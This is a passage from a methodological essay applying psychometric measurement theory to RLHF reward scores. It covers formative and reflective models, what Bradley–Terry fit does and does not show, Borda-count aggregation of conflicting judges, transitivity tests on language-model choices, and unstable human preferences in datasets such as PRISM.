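A scale can measure a person's total weight because the weights of the arms and legs add up, but it is not obvious that accuracy, clarity and tone add up to anything. If "quality" is just a name for several different merits, a critic can say that the reflective model fails regardless of what judges choose.

Psychologists and management researchers have argued over this kind of variable for decades. In 1991 Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox distinguished formative indicators from reflective ones. Edwards (2011), who rejects the formative approach, summarises the contrast in *The Fallacy of Formative Measurement*. Reflective indicators are expected to correlate and are interchangeable, so a psychologist can drop one question about dominance and still measure dominance. Each formative indicator supplies its own part of the variable, so dropping tone from the list changes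 what "quality" means. Formative indicators also need not correlate. For example, an accurate answer may be badly written.

Edwards thinks the resulting variable is ambiguous. Survey designers avoid questions that ask for a single rating of several things, such as an employee's performance, dedication and helpfulness, because nobody can tell what a high rating refers to. He argues that rating the three separately and adding up the ratings brings the ambiguity back. "Which response is better?" looks very much like a question that asks for one judgment of several things.

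Fixing the weights does not remove the ambiguity, because the meaning of the total also depends on how much each part varies. For a bundle η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ of two uncorrelated attributes,

variance of η = γ₁² × variance of x₁ + γ₂² × variance of x₂.

Suppose a score is the sum of accuracy and clarity, each with a weight of 1. In a set of responses where accuracy has a variance of 4 and clarity a variance of 1, accuracy accounts for 80% of the variation in the total. If the responses come instead from a better language model that seldom makes mistakes, and the variance of accuracy falls to 0.25, accuracy accounts for only 20%. A high total then mostly indicates clear writing, even though the formula is the same.

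A formative model with estimated weights and a residual term cannot be estimated from its indicators alone, however many there are. Researchers have to add at least two outcomes that the variable affects, and the choice of outcomes influences the weights. Edwards quotes the sociologist David Heise, who says of the resulting variable that "it is the composite that best predicts the dependent variable in the analysis". If a developer takes the judges' choices as the outcome, the fitted bundle is whatever mixture of accuracy, clarity and tone best predicts those choices, and a different panel would yield a different mixture. The developer has then measured the judges' preference, broken down into its parts, rather than quality.

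Edwards also objects to saying that the parts cause the whole. He and Richard Bagozzi had argued in 2000 that a cause must be distinct from its effect. A correct date is part of what makes a response good, so it isn't a separate cause of that goodness. He recommends reflective measures, which for a reward model might mean scoring accuracy and clarity separately, each with its own indicators.

Bollen and Adamantios Diamantopoulos defended the formative approach by rejecting seven common criticisms of it, as *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* recounts. Much of the disagreement depends on the distinction between an index and a variable that has causes. According to *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, the difference is the term ζ in the equation η = γ′x + ζ, where γ′x is the weighted total of the listed indicators. An index has no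 ζ, so the list defines it. A variable with a ζ has causes that the list leaves out, and the researcher can discover that the list is incomplete. Someone who thinks that accuracy, clarity and tone contribute to quality, and that a response may also be good in ways nobody has thought of, is using the equation with ζ.

Edwards replies that the residual represents unknown aspects of the construct, so it can't help to explain what the construct means. That seems right, but a realist about quality doesn't need the equation to define quality, only to allow that quality is more than the list. Most researchers have sided with the critics. *Reconsidering Formative Measurement* (2007) advised choosing reflective measures whenever possible, and *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* names Bollen and Diamantopoulos among the few exceptions to a general rejection.

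Much of this dispute is about measuring something by its parts, as when a researcher records income and education to measure status. Reward modelling instead uses judges' choices, which the parts influence. So quality could consist of accuracy, clarity and tone, and the choices could still reflect it, provided the parts affect the choices only through their total. In the same way, a scale's reading depends only on a person's total weight, so moving a kilogram from an arm to a leg would not change it.

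This condition can be tested. Suppose one point of accuracy adds 0.8 to a response's strength and one point of clarity adds 0.4. If both work through a single total, accuracy must also have twice the effect of clarity on anything else the total affects, such as how often users return the next week. If a point of accuracy raises that rate by 2 percentage points and a point of clarity raises it by 1, the result fits the hypothesis. If the increases are 1 and 3 percentage points, it does not, because no single total can produce both that pattern and the effects on strength. Edwards treats such mismatches as a reason to distrust formative constructs, and a realist about quality can use them to find out that she is wrong.

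The merits might be related in other ways too. Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011) list several relations between observations and constructs that the reflective model omits, including one in which the elements act directly on each other. For example, clear writing may make a judge more confident that an answer is accurate, whether or not it is. Clarity would then affect her choice both as a merit and by inflating her estimate of the answer's accuracy.

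### Why one judge chose A

A one-point difference between A and B describes a panel's choices between two responses, but it doesn't explain any particular judge's choice. Suppose half the judges care only about accuracy and choose A 96 times in 100, while the other half care only about layout and choose A 50 times in 100. The panel chooses A 73 times in 100, so A leads by one point, although no judge chooses A at the rate a one-point lead implies.

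Borsboom and colleagues describe a simulation of the same problem with people taking tests. The simulated people had different structures, with one latent variable for some and two or more for others. A model with one or two latent variables fitted everyone's answers from a single occasion excellently, although it was wrong about most of the individuals. Borsboom and colleagues think that mood and anxiety may still vary within one person along the same dimension as between people. For judges, the panel's totals can't show whether the scale that orders responses for the panel also operates in each judge's decision.

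Even a judge's stated reasons may not match her choice. Wang and colleagues studied this by comparing the written assessments of generative reward models with those of human judges. In one example, a model and a human prefer the same answer about the French Revolution. The human prefers it because the other answer contains historical errors, but the model finds no errors in either and prefers it for its structure. Several leading models gave flawed assessments for 20–30% of their correct choices, and one smaller model did so for 44%. The mismatch was rare in mathematics, because the answer to a problem is harder to guess than a choice between two responses.

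These figures are about models, and the researchers judged whether an assessment was "flawed" by its similarity to a human one. Some assessments counted as flawed may therefore give sound reasons that the human didn't mention. A model's written assessment may also be a poor guide to what produced its choice. Whatever the exact rate, two judges can make the same choice for different reasons, and the loss function uses only the choice.

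The responses raise a similar problem. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, points out that a position on a latent variable is a position in a population. Saying that John is one standard deviation above average means that 84% of people are below him. He could drop to the average because his own ability declined or because everyone else improved, and the model doesn't distinguish between these. Borsboom was replying to the philosopher Naftali Weinberger, who argued that a latent variable can be a cause in a population only if it is a cause within individuals. Borsboom thinks this doesn't follow, but he finds the purely relative reading unsatisfying, since researchers who look for genes for intelligence, for example, are looking for more than facts about rank.

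Developers also need the score to do more than rank responses. They use it to change what a language model writes, so they assume that improving a response moves it along the same dimension on which existing responses differ. This may be false. For example, longer answers may be better among existing ones because careful writers include more detail, but padding a short answer doesn't improve it. Developers can check the assumption by having a judge compare an edited response with the original.

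### One kind of indicator

Reward models also have a shortage of indicators, despite the volume of data. A developer may have a million choices, and these do allow her to test whether one number per response accounts for them. But they are all answers to the same question, from the same kind of judge, in the same format. Anything in a response that consistently sways such judges will enter the strengths along with quality. Write m for everything of this sort apart from quality, such as length or a confident tone. Then

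s(A) − s(B) = λ[q(A) − q(B)] + [m(A) − m(B)],

where λ expresses how strongly quality affects the judges. A's lead of one point could come entirely from quality. It could be 0.4 from quality and 0.6 from tone. It could even be −0.5 from quality and 1.5 from tone, with the worse response winning. All three give 73 choices in 100, and no number of further choices by the same kind of judge would separate them.

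According to Edwards, a reflective model with a single measure can be solved only if the researcher fixes in advance both the loading, which is how strongly the measure responds to the latent variable, and the variance of the error. The Bradley–Terry formula does this for s by setting the coefficient on the difference in strength to 1 and using the logistic function, which sets the spread of the error. These conventions are harmless as long as s is defined only as whatever underlies the choices. But they provide no estimate of λ, which links the choices to quality.

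Developers can calculate the loadings if they have three different measures of the same responses. Suppose they have the strengths from the judges' choices, a fact-checker's ratings and a record of how well users completed their tasks. The strengths correlate with the ratings at 0.56 and with the users' results at 0.48, and the ratings correlate with the users' results at 0.42. If the three measures share one attribute and nothing else, each correlation is the product of the two measures' loadings. The squared loading of the strengths is then 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, so their loading is 0.8. The same method gives loadings of 0.7 for the ratings and 0.6 for the users' results.

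The model fits those three correlations perfectly, but it would fit most other sets of three too, so they barely test it. Adding a fourth measure gives a stronger test. Suppose an expert reviewer's marks correlate with the first three measures at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Multiplying the correlations in pairs that cover all four measures gives 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42. The model requires these products to be equal, and each is 0.168. If the marks had correlated with the users' results at 0.50 instead of 0.30, the first product would be 0.28, and the developers would have to give up the idea that the four measures have only a single attribute in common.

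The calculation assumes that the errors in the different measures are unrelated. Expert reviewers who use the same language model to help them read would violate this assumption. Passing the test would show only that the measures have something in common. If judges, fact-checkers, users and reviewers all trust a confident tone, the measures could pass because they all track that tone. *Formative and Reflective Models*, by Stenner, Burdick and Stone, discusses whether Rasch analysis can distinguish formative from reflective measurement, and holds that no single piece of evidence matters more to a construct's definition than the causal relation between the construct and its indicators. For reward scores, that calls for evidence about what happens to the choices when a response's quality changes and its tone stays the same.

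## What the fit of a pairwise comparison model does and does not show

Few developers know what happens to judges' choices when a response gets better and its tone stays the same. They have a large set of choices and a Bradley–Terry model that fits them more or less well. We would expect a good fit if the reflective model were true, meaning that every response has a strength and judges perceive it with some error. But choices can follow the Bradley–Terry formula for other reasons, and training produces scores even when the choices don't follow it.

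### The choices before the scores

Pukdee and colleagues start from the judges' choices and ask how much of the information in them a set of scores can preserve. For each prompt and pair of responses, the training data imply a probability that judges choose one response over the other. Pukdee and colleagues call the set of these probabilities the conditional preference distribution. In the invented example, it consists of 0.73 for A over B, 0.73 for B over C and 0.88 for A over C. Comparison data have such a distribution whatever process produced the data.

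They prove that scores can reproduce the distribution exactly if, and only if, one can give each response a positive number h such that, for every pair in the data,

(frequency of A chosen, B rejected) / (frequency of B chosen, A rejected) = h(A) / h(B).

The scores are the natural logarithms of these numbers. In the example, the ratios are 2.7, 2.7 and 7.3, so the numbers 7.3, 2.7 and 1 fit. With only 60 choices of A over C, the third ratio would be 1.5, and no three numbers would have all three ratios.

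Only a loop of comparisons can violate this condition. If judges never compare A with C, they could choose A over B 51 times in 100 and B over C 99 times in 100, and some set of scores would match both figures exactly. A dataset with only two responses to each prompt contains no loops, so its choices cannot conflict with the formula. The network may still predict new choices badly, since it uses the same parameters for every prompt, but that would not show that the formula is wrong.

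The formula can also hold when nobody has judged anything. Suppose a developer labels the output of a large language model "chosen" and the output of a small one "rejected", and pairs them at random. Pukdee and colleagues show that Bradley–Terry scores always fit data of this kind, with

r(y) = ln(p₊(y) / p₋(y)),

where p₊(y) is the frequency of response y among the chosen responses to the prompt and p₋(y) its frequency among the rejected ones. A response with frequencies of 0.3 and 0.1 gets a score of ln 3, or 1.10. Another with frequencies of 0.1 and 0.2 gets −0.69. The first leads by 1.79, so it should win 86% of the time, and counting triplets gives the same figure: the first response beats the second in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of triplets and loses to it in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. The score expresses how strongly the text suggests that it came from the "chosen" pile. Its definition does not mention quality.

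Conversely, whenever Bradley–Terry scores fit a set of choices, some pair of piles would produce exactly the same preference probabilities. The theory that judges perceive strengths and the theory that texts come from two piles therefore make the same predictions about choices, so the fit is not evidence for one over the other, even if, as a realist may object, drawing texts from two piles is an odd way to collect data. If judges do perceive quality, that may be why the good responses ended up in the "chosen" pile, but the realist needs other evidence to show it.

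Pukdee and colleagues also use this result to warn that the Bradley–Terry model may be wrong for some preference data. Some developers create the chosen response by editing the rejected one, so the two are not independent.

### Training with a false model

When no suitable numbers h exist, training still has a definite result. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the average loss splits into two parts. One is a constant that no choice of scores can change. The other is proportional to an average, over the pairs in the data, of the divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. For a pair with a true probability p and a predicted probability p̂, the divergence is

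p ln(p / p̂) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p̂)),

which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. Minimising the loss therefore finds the Bradley–Terry distribution closest to the real one, whether or not the real one has the Bradley–Terry form. Statisticians call this a projection.

If judges compare each pair of the same three responses 100 times but choose A over C only 60 times, the best-fitting scores are about 0.46 for A, 0 for B and −0.46 for C.

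| Pair | Observed wins in 100 | Predicted by scores 2, 1, 0 | Predicted by the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73 | 73 | 61 |
| B over C | 73 | 73 | 61 |
| A over C | 60 | 88 | 72 |

The best-fitting scores are off by about 12 wins on every pair, but they reproduce each response's total wins. A won 73 + 60 = 133 of its 200 comparisons, and the model predicts 61 + 72 = 133. The average loss is 0.643, compared with 0.613 for predicting the three percentages exactly and 0.693 for treating all responses as equal. The old scores of 2, 1 and 0 would give a loss of 0.698, which is worse than treating all responses as equal.

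The scores 0.46, 0 and −0.46 look no different from scores that fit well, so a developer would have to return to the pairs to discover the misfit. Fitting the model nearly always produces finite scores. The exception is when some responses never lose to the rest, because their lead then grows without limit. A small penalty on large scores prevents this.

With 100 comparisons per pair, a standard likelihood-ratio test would easily detect the problem. The test statistic is about 18, and if the Bradley–Terry model were true, a value that large would occur far less than once in 1,000 trials. With a tenth as many comparisons in the same proportions, the statistic falls to 1.8, and a true model would exceed that about 18% of the time. With one judgment per pair, as in much reward-model data, the test would have almost no power to detect the problem.

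When the model doesn't fit, the scores also depend on how often judges compare each pair, because the average divergence gives more weight to pairs compared more often. With the preferences in the table, A leads C by 2 points if judges never compare A with C, by 0.93 if they compare all three pairs equally often, and by 0.48 if they compare A with C ten times as often as each of the other pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, the schedule of comparisons would affect only the precision of the scores, but here it changes the values they converge to. A's lead therefore partly reflects the developer's sampling plan.

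Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on simulated data. They assigned a score to every combination of 16 items, generated choices from the scores, and then altered the preference probabilities so that no scores could reproduce them, while keeping the closest Bradley–Terry scores the same. As the number of triplets rose from 128 to 131,072, the typical error of the learned scores against these closest scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07 with the altered data and from 0.24 to 0.10 with the unaltered data. The average error in the predicted probabilities, however, fell to 2.8 percentage points with the unaltered data but only to 6.6 with the altered data. More data made the scores more precise in both cases, so scores that settle down don't show whether the model is true.

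### Scores for different prompts

The choices determine each prompt's scores only up to an added constant, so a developer cannot use r to discard every response that scores below 1, to conclude that an assistant is worse at tax law than at cookery because its average score is lower there, or to pick the best tenth of a set of responses to different prompts. The network still outputs a score for every response, but the choices do not determine the constants in those scores, which come from the network's starting point and how it generalises.

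She can still compare two assistants on the same prompts, because each constant cancels when she subtracts one score from the other prompt by prompt. Using the score to train a language model is also safe in principle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of training methods, gives the formula for the language model that best balances the reward against the penalty for drifting from its earlier version. The new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Adding 5 to every score for a prompt multiplies all these products by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

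*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats the missing threshold as a defect of Bradley–Terry reward models, whose scores "reflect only relative preferences, not intrinsic quality". In its method, some responses are labelled good, normal or bad, and the model is trained to place each of them in the matching region of a rating scale, which gives the scale the fixed points that comparisons lack. The labels changed average accuracy over four benchmarks by only −0.3 to +0.7 percentage points, depending on the size of the model. Such a small change would be expected if the benchmarks mainly test which response is better, since ranking two responses does not require a zero. Whether the responses rated "good" on the new scale are in fact good depends on whoever assigned the labels.

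### Perfect fit without quality

A pairwise comparison model yields scores even when the model is false, and it can fit perfectly even when there is no attribute of the intended kind.

Wood (1978), cited by Borsboom and colleagues, had people toss coins and treated each toss as an answer to a test question. The results fit the Rasch model of test answers perfectly. This is because the model's probability of a correct answer is σ(0) = 0.5 when every candidate's ability equals every question's difficulty, the same as a coin's probability of heads. Somebody will still toss eight heads in ten, and a psychologist who trusted the fit would report that this person has more ability than someone who tossed four.

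If judges tossed a coin for every pair, their choices would also fit the Bradley–Terry model, with equal strengths for all responses. Developers could detect this by repeating the comparisons, because the small differences between responses in the first round wouldn't recur in the second.

Scores can fit well even when a lottery decides the comparisons. Suppose a drum holds 73 tickets marked A, 27 marked B and 10 marked C, and each comparison is decided by drawing one ticket from those belonging to the two responses. A beats B in 73 draws out of 100, B beats C in 27 out of 37 (73%), and A beats C in 73 out of 83 (88%). The scores 2, 1 and 0 fit as well as they did in the original example, and they would still fit if the draws were repeated a week later. They also measure something real that affects the result, the number of tickets each response has. A stable, well-fitting set of scores is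 therefore evidence that something about each response regularly affects the outcome, but not evidence that it is quality.

Borsboom and colleagues mention a 1981 result by Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti. For three yes-or-no observations, a latent variable that accounts for their associations exists if and only if the observations have a joint distribution, meaning that each combination of answers has a definite frequency. Three questions put to the same people always meet this condition, and a variable with eight values, one for each combination of answers, would account for the associations. Knowing that some latent variable exists therefore tells us very little, and a model has to claim more for its fit to be informative. The Bradley–Terry model does claim more, because it says that one number per response is enough to account for the comparisons.

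The second result concerns whether the variable is continuous. A factor model places people or responses on continuous scales, while a latent profile model sorts them into types. David Bartholomew showed that a profile model with a given number of types produces the same means, variances and covariances as a factor model with one scale fewer. Judged by covariances alone, the five dimensions that many psychologists use to describe personality could therefore be six types of person.

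The same ambiguity affects the test with four measures of response quality, where the products of correlations had to be equal. Suppose responses come in only two kinds, sound and flawed, in equal numbers, and sound responses are 1.6 standard deviations better than flawed ones in the judges' choices and 1.4 better in the fact-checkers' ratings. The correlation between the two measures is then ¼ × 1.6 × 1.4 = 0.56, the same figure that loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 gave, so passing the test would not show that quality comes in degrees.

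Even the spacing of the scores depends on an assumption about the distribution of noise, which is hard to test with choice data. The Bradley–Terry formula follows from Gumbel noise, while Louis Thurstone's older model assumes normally distributed noise in a judge's perception. If judges prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, Thurstone's model predicts that they will prefer A to C 89% of the time, and the Bradley–Terry model predicts 88%. It would take thousands of comparisons of A with C to tell the models apart.

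### Judges who want different things

Judges differ in knowledge, taste and instructions, but the reward model receives only the text. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for any information that affects the choices but does not reach the reward model, such as a judge's identity, her mood or the rule she was following. They assign a utility u(a, z) to each response a in hidden context z. A judge in context z chooses the response with the higher utility, and the training data contain only the resulting percentages over all contexts.

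What does one score per response then represent? They prove that it orders responses by their Borda count, a quantity from the theory of voting. The Borda count of a response is its average chance of beating the other responses:

BC(a) = average over responses b of P(a chosen over b).

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, a small penalty on large scores, and a network flexible enough to give any response any score. Under these conditions, r(a) is greater than r(b) exactly when BC(a) is greater than BC(b).

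The Borda count can rank one response above another that most judges prefer. Suppose 60% of judges rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats B 60% of the time. But B always beats C, while A beats C only 60% of the time, so on average B wins 70% of its comparisons and A wins 60%. The fitted scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, and the model wrongly predicts that A will usually lose to B. Without C, A would have scored higher than B. It is hard to see how adding a third response could change which of the first two is better, so on a realist reading at least one of the two orders is a mistake.

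Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who understand the rule have an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who favour A pretend to rank B last, B beats C only 40% of the time, its average win rate falls to 40%, and A takes first place.

The rule also does not account for how much a choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises on college admissions and learns from its users whether to mention the Pell Grant, a United States aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users come from richer families, and an answer without the grant is worth 1 point more to them. To the other 20%, an answer with it is worth 20 points more. Averaged over all users, the benefit of mentioning the grant is 4 points and that of leaving it out is 0.8. Yet users choose the answer without it 80 times in 100,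 so its learned score is higher by ln 4, or 1.39 points. The gap would be the same if the information were worth 2,000 points to the poorer students. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting numerical utilities by least squares would recover the average instead, but only if the numbers users give mean the same thing from one user to the next.

One proposal is to train the model to output a distribution of scores for each response, so that a wide distribution indicates conflicting judgments. The method was tested on a dataset that combines judgments made under two sets of instructions. One set asked judges to prefer helpful and honest responses, and the other asked them to prefer responses that did not comply with harmful requests. The method detected the conflict without information about which instructions applied.

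Detecting disagreement is easier than discovering who disagrees about what. Raheja and Pochhi, crediting Qin and colleagues, report that the distribution of annotator types cannot be identified from pairwise choices alone and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Suppose half of one panel ranks the responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A, while half of a second panel ranks them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. On both panels every pair splits 50 to 50, just as it would if everybody tossed coins. If each judge compares only one pair, no amount of data will distinguish the two panels from each other or from coin tossing. Full rankings would, because B is always in the middle on the first panel and A on the second. Recording which judge made which choice would also work, provided each judge compared all three pairs.

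### Testing for a single order

Some patterns of choice are nevertheless incompatible with any single scale of this kind. The usual test is strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if judges choose A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, they choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In the original example, A beats C 88 times, more than the required 73, so the condition holds. In the modified example, A beats C only 60 times, so the condition fails. A violation rules out the Bradley–Terry model, Thurstone's model, and any other model in which a chooser compares two fixed scores after adding independent random noise from the same distribution to each.

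Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, ran such a test on seven open-weight language models. The models compared items within four sets of 50, choosing the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two American cities, the longer-lived of two isotopes, and which of two people a runaway car should hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected people's answers to such dilemmas. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each set many times, in both orders and under four wordings of the instructions.

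The researchers ranked the items in each set by Borda count and averaged the shortfall over every group of three. Even a chooser with a single scale will show some shortfall by chance. To estimate how much, they assumed that the chance of one item beating another rises with the gap between their Borda counts, fitted the best non-decreasing curve to the data, and simulated 1,000 sets of choices from it.

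The observed shortfall exceeded the simulated one in nearly every combination of model and task, and the excess persisted with the wording and order held fixed. It was between 1 and 9 percentage points for most combinations, but only 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. With enough repetitions, even a trivial violation becomes statistically significant. Some violations were cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete.

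The simulation uses Borda counts in place of scores, an approximation that works only if the scores are close together. When a model nearly always picks the larger city, the scores are far apart, and equal gaps in Borda count may correspond to very different gaps in score. This may explain some of the excess. Running the test on choices simulated from a Bradley–Terry model with widely spread scores would show how much.

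Chawla and colleagues think each language model contains several consistent orderings and uses one of them for each choice. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry models, each with an extra chance of choosing at random. They then left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. The mixture did at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry model in most cases, with the largest gains on isotopes and moral dilemmas.

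The mixture doesn't explain all the violations. For Gemma 4 31B on the moral dilemmas, the mixture put all its weight on one ordering. A single ordering with random noise satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, yet Gemma's typical excess shortfall on the task was 3.3 percentage points. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate a mixture from correlated noise, which arises when, for example, a chooser misjudges two similar items in the same way.

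The city task is the most useful for the dispute about realism, because cities have populations whether or not anyone compares them. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver, the nineteenth-largest American city, third in two fitted orderings and forty-first in the main one. Nearly 14% of the groups of three that included Denver violated the condition, compared with an average of 5.7%. The model was a poor instrument for measuring a real attribute. Cycles in judges' choices therefore show that the choices don't follow one scale, but they don't rule out that response quality is real.

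These choosers are language models. A reward model gives each response one number, so its own predictions cannot violate the condition. The results apply to reward scores when developers use language models as judges. In that case, they suggest that the judges' choices contain structure that a single score cannot represent.

The best-known experiment on cyclic choices in people is Amos Tversky's, from 1969. His participants chose repeatedly between gambles that differed slightly in the size of the prize and the chance of winning it. Some took the larger prize when the chances were nearly equal and the better chance when the difference was large, so their choices formed cycles. Judges of responses might similarly go by friendliness when two answers are almost equally accurate and by accuracy when the gap is wide. They would then choose A over B and B over C for friendliness, but C over A for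 accuracy.

Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to human votes from the Moral Machine, but did not apply the transitivity test to them. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favored saving children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored saving doctors, executives and other high-status people over children and pregnant women. The third, with 15%, resembled neither. The votes cover 50 kinds of person, each of which appears in many comparisons.

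Human judgments of texts are usually sparser. The jokes came from a collection of 4,030, in which each joke appears in 14 pairs and five people rated each pair. If the pairs were random, few groups of three jokes would have ratings for all three pairs, and five ratings can measure a preference only in steps of 20 percentage points. To test for transitivity, a developer would need at least three responses to each prompt and a few dozen judgments of every pair. To learn whether the judges fall into types, she would also need to record who made each judgment.

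### Testing whether the latent variable is the cause

Strong stochastic transitivity concerns whether one number per response is enough. A stricter test asks whether the number stands for a common cause. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, begin with the equations of the usual reflective model:

X₁ = λ₁η + ε₁, X₂ = λ₂η + ε₂, and so on.

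VanderWeele and Vansteelandt call this the basic model. Researchers who find that it fits tend to assume the structural model as well, in which everything that affects the indicators does so through the latent variable η, and the indicators themselves affect nothing. A good fit doesn't justify this assumption, because each question in a questionnaire could have its own causes and effects and the answers could still correlate as the basic model predicts.

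Researchers can check one consequence of the structural model without observing η. In this model, any other variable Z is related to the indicators only through η, so a shift in η must move every indicator in proportion to its loading. When researchers compare the average of each indicator at two values of Z, the difference in X₁ divided by λ₁ must therefore equal the difference in X₂ divided by λ₂, and likewise for every other indicator.

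The three measures from before have loadings of 0.8 for the strengths, 0.7 for the fact-checkers' ratings and 0.6 for the users' results. If developers correct the errors in a random half of the responses and the measures rise by 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 standard deviations, dividing each rise by its loading gives 0.5, which is consistent with the structural model. If they instead add a friendly opening sentence and the measures rise by 0.40, 0 and 0.06, the quotients are 0.5, 0 and 0.1, so the structural model is false, however well the basic model fits.

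Z can be an experimental treatment, an outcome, or a variable that merely correlates with η, and the equality must hold even if a third factor explains the correlation. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the test to a life-satisfaction questionnaire, using whether respondents died during the follow-up period as Z. They found strong evidence against a single life-satisfaction variable acting as the structural model requires. Rejecting the structural model doesn't identify the correct one. There may be several latent variables, or none, or the separate answers may have their own effects.

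Reward scores again have too few different indicators, since the simplest version of the test needs at least three. Each panel of judges would also have to make enough comparisons to estimate its own set of strengths, because the equations describe continuous measurements and a single choice between two texts is far from that. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt also give a version that does not depend on estimated loadings. It uses the fact that the ratio between the shifts in two indicators must be the same whichever values of Z are compared. In either version, Z has to vary among responses to the same prompt, as the identity of the language model that wrote them does. The topic of the prompt would not work as Z, because strengths on different prompts have no common zero.

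## Evidence from the people who compare the responses

A judge who has no view about two responses still has to pick one, and her choice enters the training data in the same form as a considered judgment. Researchers can't tell the two apart from the fitted scores, so they have to test the judges again. If the strength of a response causes people to choose it, a judge who sees the same pair a week later should usually make the same choice, and rewording the question without changing its meaning should make little difference.

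### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, hardly correlated on several issues. Many of them apparently had no opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, and think people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that judges also produce non-attitudes when they evaluate responses for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method that uses reward scores. They expect preferences to be stable where one response is clearly better, and less stable where the question is abstract, unfamiliar or about values.

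The damage to a reward score depends on how people choose when they have no opinion. Suppose they toss a coin, and coin tosses make up a share π of all judgments. Then

P(A chosen over B) = (1 − π) σ(s(A) − s(B)) + π/2.

If the strengths are 2, 1 and 0, as in the invented example, and a fifth of judgments are random, A beats B 68 times in 100 instead of 73, and beats C 80 times instead of 88. A's lead, calculated separately for each pair, falls from 1 point to 0.78 over B and from 2 points to 1.42 over C. The scores move closer together but stay in the same order. The order may change if people without an opinion follow a habit, such as clicking on the longer text. If judges with an opinion choose A over B 55 times in 100, and a fifth of all judgments go to B because it is longer, A wins only 44 times in 100.

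The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often have no ready-made ranking of the options and, when asked, put a preference together from whatever considerations come to mind. Sarah Lichtenstein and Slovic had shown in 1971 that people may choose one option over another and then rate the rejected option higher.

Constructed preferences need not be random. If every judge reads the same instructions on the same screen, the scores may fit the judges' choices well and come out the same in a second round. But suppose judges choose A over B 73 times in 100 when the instructions mention accuracy first, and 45 times when they mention friendliness first. A's score goes from one point above B's to 0.2 below it. An operationalist would expect this, since different instructions are different operations. A realist has to say that at least one set of instructions distorts the judges' perception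 of quality. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that developers can reasonably train on it. They object when the variation comes from features that a model should not learn, such as surface wording or the order of presentation.

Response quality could still be real if judges had either problem, just as Denver has a population although a language model misranked it.

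### Asking the same judge twice

If 73 of 100 judges choose A over B, repeating the comparison can show whether 73 firmly prefer A and 27 firmly prefer B, or whether all 100 just lean towards A. Firm judges would all make the same choice again, while judges who each choose A with probability 0.73 would repeat their choice 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²).

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on how language models use what they remember, reports that ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. When they had first called a response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases (58.6%), not far above the 50% expected by chance. The researchers then tested their models only on the stronger preferences.

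With so few comparisons, the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Even an exact figure would have more than one explanation. Judges who each pick their favourite 80% of the time would agree with themselves 68% of the time. So would a group in which 36% of judgments are firm and the other 64% are coin tosses, which is closer to what Converse suspected. A third round would not separate these explanations, because both predict that 52% of judgments would match all three times. For four rounds the predictions are 41% and 44%, so telling weak preferences from absent ones by consistency alone would take a great deal of data.

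### Identical replies in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated judgments in existing data. Most preference datasets contain hardly any, because developers seldom ask the same person to judge the same output again. One exception is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), which contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see.

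The reanalysis began with 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated. In 136 pairs (19.9%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. Ghafouri and colleagues then kept only the cases with the same prompt, reply and language model, which left 44 with differences of 15 to 90 points and an average of 35. They sorted these cases into four kinds, partly by whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about such content.

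| Classification | Cases | Example, with one person's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | An ordinary reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact, such as inattention | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 |

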